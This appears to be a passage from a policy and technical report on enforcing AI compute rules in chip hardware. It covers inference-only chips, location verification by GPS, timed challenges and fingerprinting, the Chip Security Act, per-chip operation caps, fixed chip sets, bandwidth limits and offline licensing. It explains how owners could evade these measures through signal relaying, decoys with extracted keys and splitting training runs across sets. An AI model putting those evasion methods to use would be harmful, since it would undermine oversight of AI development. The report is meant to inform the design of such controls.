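To prevent training, the restrictions would have to apply to whole models. A chip that accepts any matrix multiplication can perform a backward pass, because a backward pass consists largely of matrix multiplications. An inference-only chip could accept a model, lock its weights and offer a single command to run it on new data. This could guarantee that the chip never calculates an update, without relying on power measurements or checks for suspicious programs.

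An inference-only chip could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning on other machines, which would send it new weights after each update. A slow outside connection, as in a fixed set of chips, would make it hard to replace the weights often. The inference-only chip would also block small, permitted training runs and most scientific computing, and its owner could not use a new type of model that its commands did not support.

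Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting existing software such as PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, so that developers do not have to learn an entirely new system. But such tools were not designed to restrain their users, and the adapted version could contain loopholes. The firmware must also ensure that the approved interface is the only way to reach the hardware.

### What depends on people and institutions

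Neither a perfect compute graph nor a restricted interface would reveal the end use. In the earlier example of two laboratories that process the same chemistry papers, both would accurately declare the same graph.

The data can sometimes provide evidence of what a workload is for. A chip could run a small language model that reads prompts and refuses explicit requests for help with making a poison. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar local reviewer for records of the chip's work. However, a toxicologist and a poisoner can ask the same question, and the chip's owner can translate or encode the text before it reaches the chip.

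The user's identity is just as uncertain. A chip can check that someone holds a secret key, but not whether that person stole it or is working for someone else. In a cloud data center, the user may change every hour while the chip's owner stays the same. Ansari describes rules that would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, beneficial owners and stated purposes, much as banks do. These checks rely on documents and on staff who can question them.

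Legal exemptions can cause identical computations to be treated differently. Under New York's revenue test, two companies could train the same model on the same number of chips and only one would have legal duties. The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university's model could therefore be exempt during training and lose the exemption years later, when a company starts selling access to it.

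## Why a chip cannot establish where it is

The US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet by one estimate smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into the country in 2024 and 2025 (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). Smuggling a chip into China would be pointless if it did not work there, but the chip would need a reliable way to determine which country it was in.

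### The same record in two countries

A distributor could deliver a chip to a data center in Malaysia or divert it to China, where an identical server would run the same programs. The server's power supply turns either country's mains electricity into the same low voltage, and the cooling system keeps the chip at the same temperature. The chip has no power during either journey, so it records nothing on the way. Its cycle count, memory contents, instructions, link traffic and factory data are the same in both cases. A rule against running the chip in China permits the first case and forbids the second, so the rule is not local.

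The manufacturer could store a map of every border on the chip, but the map would not show where the chip is. An extra sensor might seem to be enough, because the two cases here differ physically while the chip is working, unlike the case of the two laboratories that process the same chemistry papers.

### Satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver, such as the GPS unit in a phone, picks up signals from several satellites. Each signal contains the satellite's position and the time of sending. The receiver compares the arrival times and calculates its own position. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the accuracy at about 3 to 100 metres.

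GPS signals may not reach the inside of a data center, so the chip would probably need an outdoor antenna. The owner controls the cable from that antenna and can connect it to a transmitter that imitates the satellites. According to IAPS, faking GPS signals can cost as little as $200.

Authenticated signals are harder to fake. O'Gara and colleagues mention two services that provide them: STL (Satellite Time and Location) and OS-NMA, from the EU's Galileo satellites. Galileo adds a code to its navigation data and broadcasts the key only afterwards. A receiver can then check the code, which a forger could not have computed before the key was released.

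The owner can still forward genuine signals. Suppose the owner puts an antenna on a roof in Malaysia and sends everything it picks up through 3,000 km of fiber to a chip in China. The codes are valid and the time between signals is unchanged, so the chip calculates the antenna's position instead of its own. The only difference is that all the signals arrive about 15 milliseconds late.

O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that a secure clock near the chip may be necessary. The quartz clock from an earlier example, which errs by 20 parts per million, can drift by 15 milliseconds in less than 13 minutes. The chip would have to keep correcting that clock using the same signals the clock was supposed to check. A clock accurate to one part in ten billion would take more than four years to drift that far, so it could reveal the delay if the owner could not tamper with the clock.

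### Network addresses and nearby transmitters

An internet address indicates a location only because network operators and registries record where it is used. An accelerator usually communicates through a server, and the owner's network may give that server a private address that thousands of other networks also use. An outside website receives the address of the machine that forwarded the traffic, and the owner can rent such a machine in another country.

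A chip could also estimate its location by detecting signals from Wi-Fi routers and mobile phone masts whose positions are in a database. IAPS estimates that this method is accurate to 50–500 metres in good conditions, but it typically requires adding an antenna to the chip and relies on insecure infrastructure. An owner could fake the location by putting the chip in a metal enclosure with a few transmitters that broadcast the names of routers in another city.

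### Motion sensing from a known start

A chip with motion sensors could in principle track its own journey from the factory to the data center without any outside signal. The manufacturer would store the factory's position on the chip, and the chip would calculate its later positions by adding up every acceleration and turn it measured.

In practice, small measurement errors build up. The navigation units in airliners, which are far better than the sensors in a phone, drift by about one nautical mile (1.85 km) per hour. At that rate, the error would exceed 900 km after three weeks in transit. The chip can't correct the drift by assuming it is stationary whenever its sensors detect no acceleration, because they also detect none on a ship or aircraft moving smoothly at a constant speed.

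The record must also be unbroken, so the sensors need power throughout shipping and storage, as those in a tamper-responsive enclosure do. If the battery fails for a day, which the owner can cause, the chip could be almost anywhere when the power returns.

A simpler device would stop the chip if anyone moved it after installation. The chip could enforce this rule locally, but the rule would tie it to wherever its first user installed it. A smuggler who diverted the chip before installation could install it in China, and it would work there. To confirm that the first installation was in the right country, someone would have to send the chip a signed message.

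### Timed challenges from reference servers

A server at a known location can limit where a chip might be by timing the chip's replies. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the exchange works like this:

1. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other chip has, and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
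4. The server converts the reply time into a distance.

No signal can outrun light, which travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes one millisecond, the signals there and back covered at most 300 km, so the chip is within 150 km of the server. Light travels about a third more slowly in glass fiber, which reduces the limit to about 100 km. In general:

maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

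The table applies this to a server in Tokyo, which is almost 1,100 km from the nearest point in China.

| Reply time | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance in fiber | Rules out China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km | Yes |
| 6 ms | 900 km | 600 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Only if the signals used fiber |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | No |

The distance limits based on fiber hold only if the owner has no faster route. Radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light, so a conservative limit would be 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time.

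If several servers time the same chip, the chip must lie within the maximum distance of each one, which narrows the possible area. IAPS expects precision of 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and conditions. That may be enough to distinguish Japan from China, but it is less useful near a border. To show that a chip 20 km from a restricted country is outside it, a server right beside the chip would need a reply within 0.13 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign the reply.

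### Late replies and early replies

An owner can easily delay a reply. If the chip in Tokyo could answer in 6 milliseconds but the owner holds the answer back until 20, the server can no longer rule out China. The delay enlarges the area where the chip might be, but it does not make the chip appear to be in any particular place. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then assume the worst, so an honest owner has good reason to answer quickly.

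To seem close, a distant chip would have to reply early by signing the random number before it arrived, which it cannot do because neither the chip nor its owner can predict the number. This is the main advantage over satellite navigation, where the owner can receive a genuine signal at one place and forward it to a chip at another, and the chip will calculate the position of the receiving antenna instead of its own.

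This protection is weaker if the server uses typical internet speeds instead of the speed of light. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes and waits at busy switches, so some methods use a lower speed. If a server allows 60 km for each millisecond of reply time, it would place a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds within 600 km, but an owner with a direct private cable could keep the chip 1,000 km away. O'Gara et al. and IAPS both warn about such cables, known as dark fiber. Using the speed of light prevents this error but enlarges the area where the chip could be, so the operator needs more servers close to the chips.

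Even if nobody is cheating, a busy network can delay a chip's reply too much to show that the chip is where it is allowed to be. The server can repeat the challenge and keep the fastest reply, because each valid reply sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, and the fastest reply sets the tightest limit.

### What the chip learns from the exchange

After a timed challenge, the server has an estimate of the chip's distance, but the chip has received only a random number. The chip's signature on that number would be the same in Tokyo or Beijing. To act on its location, the chip would need the server to send it the estimate.

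IAPS notes that either side can start the exchange, so a chip could instead time a server's reply. The manufacturer would store the server's position and public key on the chip. The chip would send the server a random number, wait for the signed reply, and calculate its maximum distance from the server by itself. But the reply is outside information, and the owner might interfere with the chip's clock. If the clock ran at half speed, the chip would measure a 20-millisecond wait as 10 milliseconds.

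Chips could also time one another's replies. Fast replies within a cluster would show that its chips were close together, but the times would stay the same if the owner moved the whole cluster to another country. At least one chip would still need to get its position from a trustworthy outside source.

### Decoys

A valid signature proves only that a device with the chip's private key replied. If the owner extracts the key, a cheap decoy near the server can answer the challenges while the real chip works abroad. Timed challenges therefore depend on the same key protection as attestation.

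*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves even between chips of the same model. A program makes a chip's processing blocks race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed serves as a fingerprint. A server sends a different starting number each time, which changes the race, so the owner can't reuse an old answer. Before a chip is sold, the manufacturer or a regulator must record its answers to a set of secret starting numbers.

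In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run and every time from the better of two runs. This comparison used only two starting numbers. The test did not cover large numbers of chips or show whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age or change temperature.

Timing is also a difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the server has to subtract from the reply time because a signal could circle the Earth many times in that period. If an owner made the program run just 1% faster, it would finish 29 milliseconds sooner, and the owner could move the chip 2,900 km farther away by fiber without slowing the reply. Tee and Happel recognize that owners might speed up the program by raising the chip's clock rate or rewriting the code. As tested, the fingerprint is a better check on a chip's identity than on its location.

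### Costs and effectiveness

In October 2026, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published an assessment of location checks for export controls. The assessment compared physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote it, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed challenges met all four criteria.

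In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, the expected number of diverted chips found per dollar was never higher for inspections than for timed challenges. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in timed challenges and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. The simulations cannot show how many smugglers either method would deter, which Feldgoise calls unknowable.

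Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also rate both methods highly. They point out that timed challenges reveal little while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse and not yet connected, because a chip that never answers might have been smuggled or might still be in its box. The two studies differ on returning chips for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald rate short-notice requests for randomly chosen chips highly, whereas CSET found that inspections by mail were not secure enough.

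Physical inspections can fail too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working copies, with manufacturer labels and serial numbers, to replace servers that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. A timed challenge would have exposed the copies, because they could not have produced the missing chips' signatures.

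The servers for such challenges need not be expensive. IAPS estimated that a software-based system, which needs no new hardware on the chips, would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The estimate covers detecting smuggling and excludes the cost of building chips that can withstand a state trying to extract their keys.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and its original version required a location verification mechanism, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

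The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is more flexible. According to Rehman (2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), the Commerce Department would have one year after enactment to choose and require one of about four kinds of mechanism, including periodic on-site audits and timed challenges. It would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random, so owners could prepare for them.

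Under this version, a failure to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries would be reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, but the chip would not have to stop working. The 2025 draft had likewise postponed measures such as slowing chips down until after a feasibility study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which criticized the draft for leaving open how to verify location if an attacker compromised the chip's secure hardware.

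As of 4 December 2026, the Act was close to passing. According to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, and Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and Bloomberg expected the text of this one within days. As Faisal describes it, the Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so companies might be able to comply without timed challenges.

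### Industry objections and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this," but had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview.

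Foster supports the bill, but other evidence also suggests that the basic technique works. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also supports the bill, says that prototypes already run on H100s. Google tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, according to two sources in Reuters's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. But Google has no reason to deceive itself, so its experience shows little about owners who want to hide their chips. Trade associations want tests at a global scale before any requirement takes effect. The Action Fund replies that such tests cannot happen if the industry opposes deployment until they are complete.

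Nvidia has since begun to require some location checks itself. On 30 November 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). This requirement applies to Nvidia's customers, but a smuggler who buys chips through intermediaries has not agreed to it.

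Even a correct location may not reveal who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could serve an American cloud company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. Timed challenges would produce the same result in both cases.

### A chip that stops without recent proof of location

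Without outside information, a chip could enforce a ban on working in China only by stopping everywhere, because any of its internal records could also have come from a chip in China. A more useful chip would stop unless it received recent, signed evidence of its location. IAPS calls this "region locking" and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in printers from the same region. But a printer and its cartridge only have to compare codes that the manufacturer gave them, not measure where they are.

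A trusted server would send the AI chip a timed challenge. If the reply ruled out every restricted country, the server would sign a certificate containing the chip's identity number, the result and an expiry date. The chip would check the signature and work until that date. A milder version could restrict the chip's fast links instead of stopping it. Both versions rely on outside information, so the chip could not enforce the rule on its own.

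The certificate shows only where the chip was at the time of the challenge, so an owner could move it immediately afterwards. With a 29-day certificate, an H100 at 40% utilization could perform up to 10^21 more operations before it stopped, minus any lost during the move. A one-day certificate would reduce the limit to about 3.5 × 10^19, but a server outage lasting more than a day could stop honest owners' chips as well.

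Some data centers keep their machines off the internet for security, and O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with such sites as an open problem. The chips there could not obtain new certificates without a connection for timed challenges, so they would stop working even if nobody had moved them.

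## Approximating a frontier-training threshold with local rules

A chip that cannot prove its location can only work everywhere or nowhere. A limit on training compute allows options between these extremes, because chips can count their own operations and recognize the members of a closed set. This section uses the rule "no unapproved training run above 10^26 operations", which is stricter than any current law, to examine how much of a threshold these abilities can enforce.

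### The rule, clause by clause

Each part of the rule depends on different facts.

| Clause | What a chip can check alone | What it lacks | Local substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 operations | Its own operations | The operations of other chips | Cap each chip |
| A single run | Nothing reliable | Which jobs built on one another's results | Count all work as one run |
| Training | Signs that an owner can disguise | What happens to the results | Count all arithmetic |
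| Unapproved | Nothing | The regulator's decision | Treat all work as unapproved |
| Power to revise the number | The date, if it has a clock | The new number | Fix the number, or a schedule of numbers, at the factory |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that could block large training runs unless the user has specific authorization. That authorization would have to come from outside the chip. A manufacturer could instead set the approval at the factory, by building chips without limits for a buyer the regulator has already approved. But the approval would then cover every run on those chips rather than a particular one. The regulator could not withdraw it, and anyone who stole the chips or bought them second-hand would get it too.

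A schedule has a similar weakness. A chip with a reliable clock could double its cap every year, but the manufacturer would have to choose that rate years in advance.

With all five substitutes, the rule becomes "no closed group of chips may ever perform more than 10^26 operations, for any purpose". Without closed groups, the limit has to cover every chip that an owner might combine.

### A cap on each chip

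To guarantee the total with caps alone, a designer has to divide it by the largest number of chips that could join a run:

cap per chip = 10^26 ÷ number of chips

The table shows how long an H100 could work under each cap, at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers.

| Chips that an owner might combine | Cap per chip (operations) | Working life |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^22 | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 10^21 | 29 days |
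| 450,000 | 2.2 × 10^20 | 6.4 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10^20 | 2.9 days |

A cap of 10^21 operations per chip stops the 100,000-chip run at 10^26 operations, but it also stops a chip that has done nothing but answer users' questions for 29 days. A model with 405 billion weights needs about 8.1 × 10^11 operations per token, so each chip could process about 1.2 billion tokens before it stopped for good. At 10% utilization, more typical of a lightly used service, the same allowance would last 116 days.

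The manufacturer also has to guess the number of chips. If one owner could gather the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled into China, a cap of 10^21 operations per chip would allow a training run of 4.5 × 10^26 operations. A cap low enough to prevent this would end every chip's working life within a week.

### A fixed set

A fixed set solves this problem because the manufacturer decides how many chips can work together. If no useful work enters from other sets, the most that can go into one model is:

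maximum = number of chips × operations per second per chip × working life

At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, 256 H100s perform about 10^17 operations per second, or 9.7 × 10^24 in three years, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. At their top 16-bit speed, they could reach 2.4 × 10^25 in the same time, and 8-bit arithmetic would double that.

For newer hardware, Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for limiting traffic in AI data centers, assumes that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips performs 2.88 × 10^17 8-bit operations per second at 40% utilization. This figure probably includes the extra speed that a chip gains by skipping zeros, which ordinary training does not use. The table therefore assumes half that speed for 8-bit numbers and a quarter of it for 16-bit numbers.

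| Set, over three years | 16-bit, 40% utilization | 16-bit, top speed | 8-bit, 40% utilization | 8-bit, top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 H100s | 9.7 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| One GB200 rack (72 chips) | 6.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Eight GB200 racks (576 chips) | 5.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

A single rack stays below 10^26 in every column, even at Lucid Computing's higher speed. But it could exceed the EU's threshold in a little over two years of 8-bit work at 40% utilization. A set the size of Nvidia's eight-rack Vera Rubin configuration would be too large for a 10^26 limit even if its chips were no faster than the GB200.

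These limits also assume that owners retire their chips after three years. A set that runs for six years can do twice as much.

### Adding a counter to the set

A lifetime counter makes the limit independent of speed, number format and age. The manufacturer divides 10^26 by the number of chips in the set and caps each chip's lifetime operations at the result. The set can then never exceed 10^26 operations, however its owner uses it. The designer can choose a small set that lasts a long time or a large set that stops sooner. The times below again assume H100s at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers.

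| Chips in the set | Cap per chip (operations) | Working life under the cap | Time for a permitted run of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 31 years | 3.1 years |
| 2,600 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 3 years | 111 days |
| 100,000 | 10^21 | 29 days | 3 days |

For a set of 256 chips, the cap barely restricts the owner, because the chips will be obsolete before they reach it. The owner is limited instead by the small size of the set. For a set of 100,000, permitted runs are fast, but all the chips reach the cap and stop after a month.

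A set of 2,600 chips is a compromise, but how long it lasts before reaching the cap depends on the number format. If the owner uses 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, the chips reach the cap in about 18 months. For the EU's threshold, all the caps would have to be a tenth as high, and a set of 256 chips would last only three years with 16-bit numbers.

### The outside connection

The set also needs a limit on its connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest one megabit per second for 128 chips, or two megabits per second for 256. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two servers with two A100s each. The servers exchanged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second during ordinary training and an average of about 10 kilobytes per second during text generation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of one megabyte per second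 for this setup.

Loading a model exceeded their limit, but the work that followed did not. At two megabits per second, a set would need more than five weeks to load a model with 810 gigabytes of weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading moves data in only one direction, while training moves it in both. The chips could therefore limit only outgoing data. A set could then load a new model in minutes but would still need more than five weeks to send that model's gradients to another set.

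The complete package tested below has three parts. Secure boot protects the rules. A counter stops each chip at 3.9 × 10^23 operations. A factory list restricts fast communication to 256 H100s, which together can send at most two megabits per second to anything else.

### Four test cases

Suppose a company runs an inference service that answers text questions with 100,000 H100s, divided into 391 sets with about 20 terabytes of memory each. Lucid Computing estimates that a leading model has 6 trillion weights, which take up 6 terabytes at 8 bits each, so every set could hold its own copy. The outgoing connection could carry the answers, and the counter would not stop the chips within their useful life.

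A service that generates images would have more trouble staying under the package's limit. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, image generation at one request every two seconds produced bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second, nearly three times the limit for all 256 chips. Short video clips produced less traffic because the chips took longer to make each one.

Lucid Computing would allow each rack one gigabit per second, partly to accommodate image workloads. But at that speed, sets of accelerators training a Llama-sized model could exchange compressed updates in about a minute and a half. A limit loose enough for image services would therefore barely slow the best methods for splitting training across sets.

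A university has a cluster of 512 H100s, which make up two sets. Researchers can train small models, fine-tune larger ones and run simulations within either set. They cannot run a climate simulation across both sets if its two halves must exchange data at every step. Running all 512 chips for a week at 40% utilization would perform 1.2 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the threshold.

The outgoing limit may be an even greater burden. Each set can send out about 22 gigabytes a day, so a terabyte of simulation results would take 46 days to send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test weather simulation or other non-AI work, so their results for text show little about how much the limits would hinder science.

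Suppose a developer connects all 391 sets in one building and trains a frontier model in the usual way. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, every set would have to send 810 gigabytes of gradients at each step. At two megabits per second, one step would take 37 days instead of 6.2 seconds, so the package prevents the run.

It would do the same to a developer with a regulator's approval. It would also prevent many runs that need no approval, because a single set can perform only about 8 × 10^23 operations in three months. One set would need between three and 31 years to train any of the roughly 15 models that Epoch AI estimates took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A rule meant to apply from 10^26 operations therefore affects runs about a hundred times smaller if their developers want results within a few months.

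The same developer could split the run over many sets by using low-communication training and exchanging compressed updates once every 500 steps. For the Llama-sized model, each set would train for 52 minutes and then take about 12 hours to send its update. The run would therefore take about 15 times as long, or more than 14 months instead of 29 days. Each chip would finish having performed 10^21 operations, far below its cap, and no set would have any record of the run's total.

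This estimate assumes that two methods work well together at a scale nobody has tested, and it leaves out the loss from averaging 391 copies of the model. But the developer could also train for about 7,000 steps between exchanges and send each update during the next round. That would remove the delay but reduce quality by an unknown amount.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried a simpler version with updates every 500 steps, which reduced the total traffic of a small training run from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the run because the updates left in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. A patient owner could spread out the bursts, since sending 100 gigabytes at their proposed limit of one megabyte per second takes only 28 hours.

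The sets' limited memory makes larger models somewhat harder to train. Lucid Computing calculates that training takes 8 to 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a set of 256 H100s could train a model with at most 1.3 to 2.6 trillion weights. A developer would have to divide a larger model among several sets, which would need to exchange intermediate results constantly.

Lucid Computing estimates that its design would make training a model with 60 trillion weights at least 350 times as expensive. An AI model produced this estimate, and nobody has built the design. The estimate also depends on a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen rack, so that racks cannot easily pass results to a particular partner. If the owner decides which racks are behind each router, the factor could fall to 25. A fixed set that uses no outside information has no such router.

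Reinforcement learning would be easier to split than ordinary training. Most sets could generate attempts and send them out as text, which fits within the limit. One set could use these attempts to update the model and send the new weights to all the others. With compressed updates, it could send them about twice a day.

| Case | Effect of the package | Permitted work it blocks | Forbidden work it misses |
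|---|---|---|---|
| Large inference service | Text works normally | Busy image services | Generating text for a large reinforcement learning run |
| University cluster | Each set works separately | Simulations across sets, large outputs | Further training of a model already above the threshold |
| Frontier run at one site | Prevents it | Approved runs, and most runs between 10^24 and 10^26 | None, if the hardware is secure |
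| Run split over many sets | Slows it about 15-fold, or less with rarer exchanges | Approved runs of the same kind | An unapproved run by a patient developer |

Changing the size of the sets would not remove both kinds of error. With 2,600 chips per set, a permitted run of 10^25 operations would take less than four months. But 100,000 chips would then form only 39 sets, and each would need an outgoing limit of about 20 megabits per second to serve text at the same rate per chip. A run split across the sets would take only about 2.4 times as long as an ordinary one.

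### How a fixed limit ages

A threshold of 10^26 operations would no longer single out frontier training by the end of a chip's life. According to Ansari, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued for three years, the largest runs would grow 64-fold, and a factory limit meant only for the frontier would also restrict many ordinary developers.

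Meanwhile, developers find ways to achieve the same abilities with fewer operations. For example, if the necessary compute halved every year, a run of 10^26 operations three years from now could produce a model that would take 8 × 10^26 today. A limit meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability would therefore become too weak, even as a limit meant for the frontier became too strict.

Developers can also start from an existing model. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 1% would be 10^24 operations, which a set of 256 H100s could perform in less than four months. The set's counters would record only the fine-tuning.

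Aarne and Petrie do not think that such progress defeats compute limits in general. More efficient methods also help the developers with the most compute, who can therefore stay ahead and use their models to build defences against weaker ones. In their view, regulators need to control only the moving frontier, and countries would keep renegotiating the thresholds. This argument depends on being able to change the threshold, so it does not apply to a chip whose limit is fixed for life.

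Legislators could also decide that the original threshold was too low. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. Chips with a factory limit based on 10^25 would still enforce that limit after the law changed.

Limiting chips to small sets restricts training less as chips get faster. In 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, 256 H100s would need almost 16 years to perform 10^26 operations, while 256 GB200 chips would need about six. The counter would still stop both sets at the same total. But a future set might reach that total in a year, and many such sets could train together while depending less on the slow connections between them. The manufacturer can make the sets smaller in each new generation, but it can't shrink the ones it has already sold.

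Petrie and Aarne find it hard to decide how much a permanent baseline ruleset, under which an accelerator would keep working at reduced speed, should allow. If it allows too much, regulators have little control, and if it allows too little, owners get hardly any benefit from the guarantee that their accelerators will keep working.

### Chips already sold

These limits affect only the accelerators that have them. A developer with 100,000 unrestricted H100s can complete about 38 runs of 10^26 operations in three years without using any of the new chips. The new chips could then serve the finished models, since the package allows them to load weights from anywhere.

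By the estimates given earlier, replacing the older chips at the frontier could take up to eight years. Meanwhile, strict limits on new chips would make unrestricted ones more valuable. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose an international census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records and government registries. Owners would register their chips and accept some oversight, and manufacturers could recall a fraction of the chips to add the missing hardware.

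Aarne and Petrie expect the census to cover most chips, because a few multinational companies own the vast majority. They doubt it could be complete, since governments might falsify records or hide data centers. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, even though some are nearly as powerful as data center chips. Recalling the cards already in people's homes would be impractical, and a company that bought enough of them for a large cluster would attract attention. All of these measures rely on people and records, so using them to cover the older chips means giving up the aim of enforcing rules without outside information.

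### Whether a coarse limit is worth its cost

Supporters of such limits do not expect them to match a legal threshold exactly. O'Gara and colleagues want cluster limits to restrict high-risk training while still allowing smaller training runs and inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider bandwidth limits promising because they are simple, cheap and reveal little about the work. Engineers could install a software version in a few weeks, but an owner could easily falsify its readings, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin would need more secure hardware before relying on it.

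*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal for the United States, lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the possible conditions for selling chips abroad. They would be meant to prevent buyers from training powerful models without authorization. The proposal suggests phasing in the requirements because some of the mechanisms may need years of research.

Ansari is more sceptical, and in April 2026 rated networking limits inside chips as "speculative" and found no quantitative study of a bandwidth limit that would stop frontier training without harming legitimate high-performance computing. The later work by Sarbakysh and Moskvin and by Lucid Computing gives numbers for AI services, but not for scientific computing. Ansari also cites Puri's warning that lowering compute thresholds to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

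Lucid Computing acknowledges that its design, which restricts each rack to running finished models, would also disrupt developers' debugging, fine-tuning and research with custom software. The package tested here allows all of these within a set, so it cannot prevent forbidden training that fits within a set.

The disagreement depends partly on what the buyer could get otherwise. A restricted set of chips gives useful computing power to a foreign company that export controls would otherwise prevent from buying any advanced chips, but it is less useful to a university or approved developer than the ordinary chips they could buy instead. The same restrictions could therefore be reasonable as a condition of export but too burdensome as a rule for every chip sold.

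## What small amounts of outside information add

The combined local limits stop even a developer who has a regulator's approval, because the chips have no record of it. A signed message of about 100 bytes could provide that record. Chips that accept such messages can enforce a training threshold much more fully, but whoever signs the messages gains power over everyone who owns the chips.

### How offline licensing works

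In the 2024 design by Petrie, the message is a small file called a licence. It contains the number of the chip it is for, a serial number, an allowance of clock cycles and the regulator's signature. After secure boot, the chip follows these steps:

1. It looks in its memory for a valid licence. The licence must name this chip, grant a plausible allowance and have a higher serial number than any licence the chip has already used. Its signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
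2. If there is no valid licence, the chip displays an error message and refuses to compute.
3. If there is one, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and returns to step 1.

The chip number keeps an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the serial number keeps the owner from using it twice. A chip can store several licences in advance, so it can keep working while the owner waits for the next one.

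A licence's chip number, serial number and allowance fit into 32 bytes, and a common type of signature takes another 64. With Petrie's example allowance of 10^15 cycles, an H100 that runs for its whole three-year life uses about 170 licences, which add up to only 16 kilobytes of outside information.

At 40% utilization, one such licence covers 2.2 × 10^20 operations per chip, or 2.2 × 10^25 for 100,000 chips. The 29-day run to 10^26 therefore takes five licences per chip, and the regulator can stop it within about six days. This works only if the owner has no spare licences, because a month's unused licences would cover the entire run. Licences therefore need expiry dates, or the regulator needs proof that each chip has used its old ones, which requires the chip to send a message out.

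### Delivery through a one-way link

A licence can arrive by any route, including a memory stick. Petrie suggests that owners of chips with no internet connection email the regulator a list of chip numbers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also describes licences that someone can deliver physically and a chip can check offline. But it also calls for chips to prove their compliance at regular intervals, which requires a way to send data out.

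Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The regulator could get the chip numbers from the manufacturer, so no data would have to leave the data center. The chips could not confirm that a licence had arrived, but the sender could safely repeat it, because a chip ignores any licence whose serial number it has already used.

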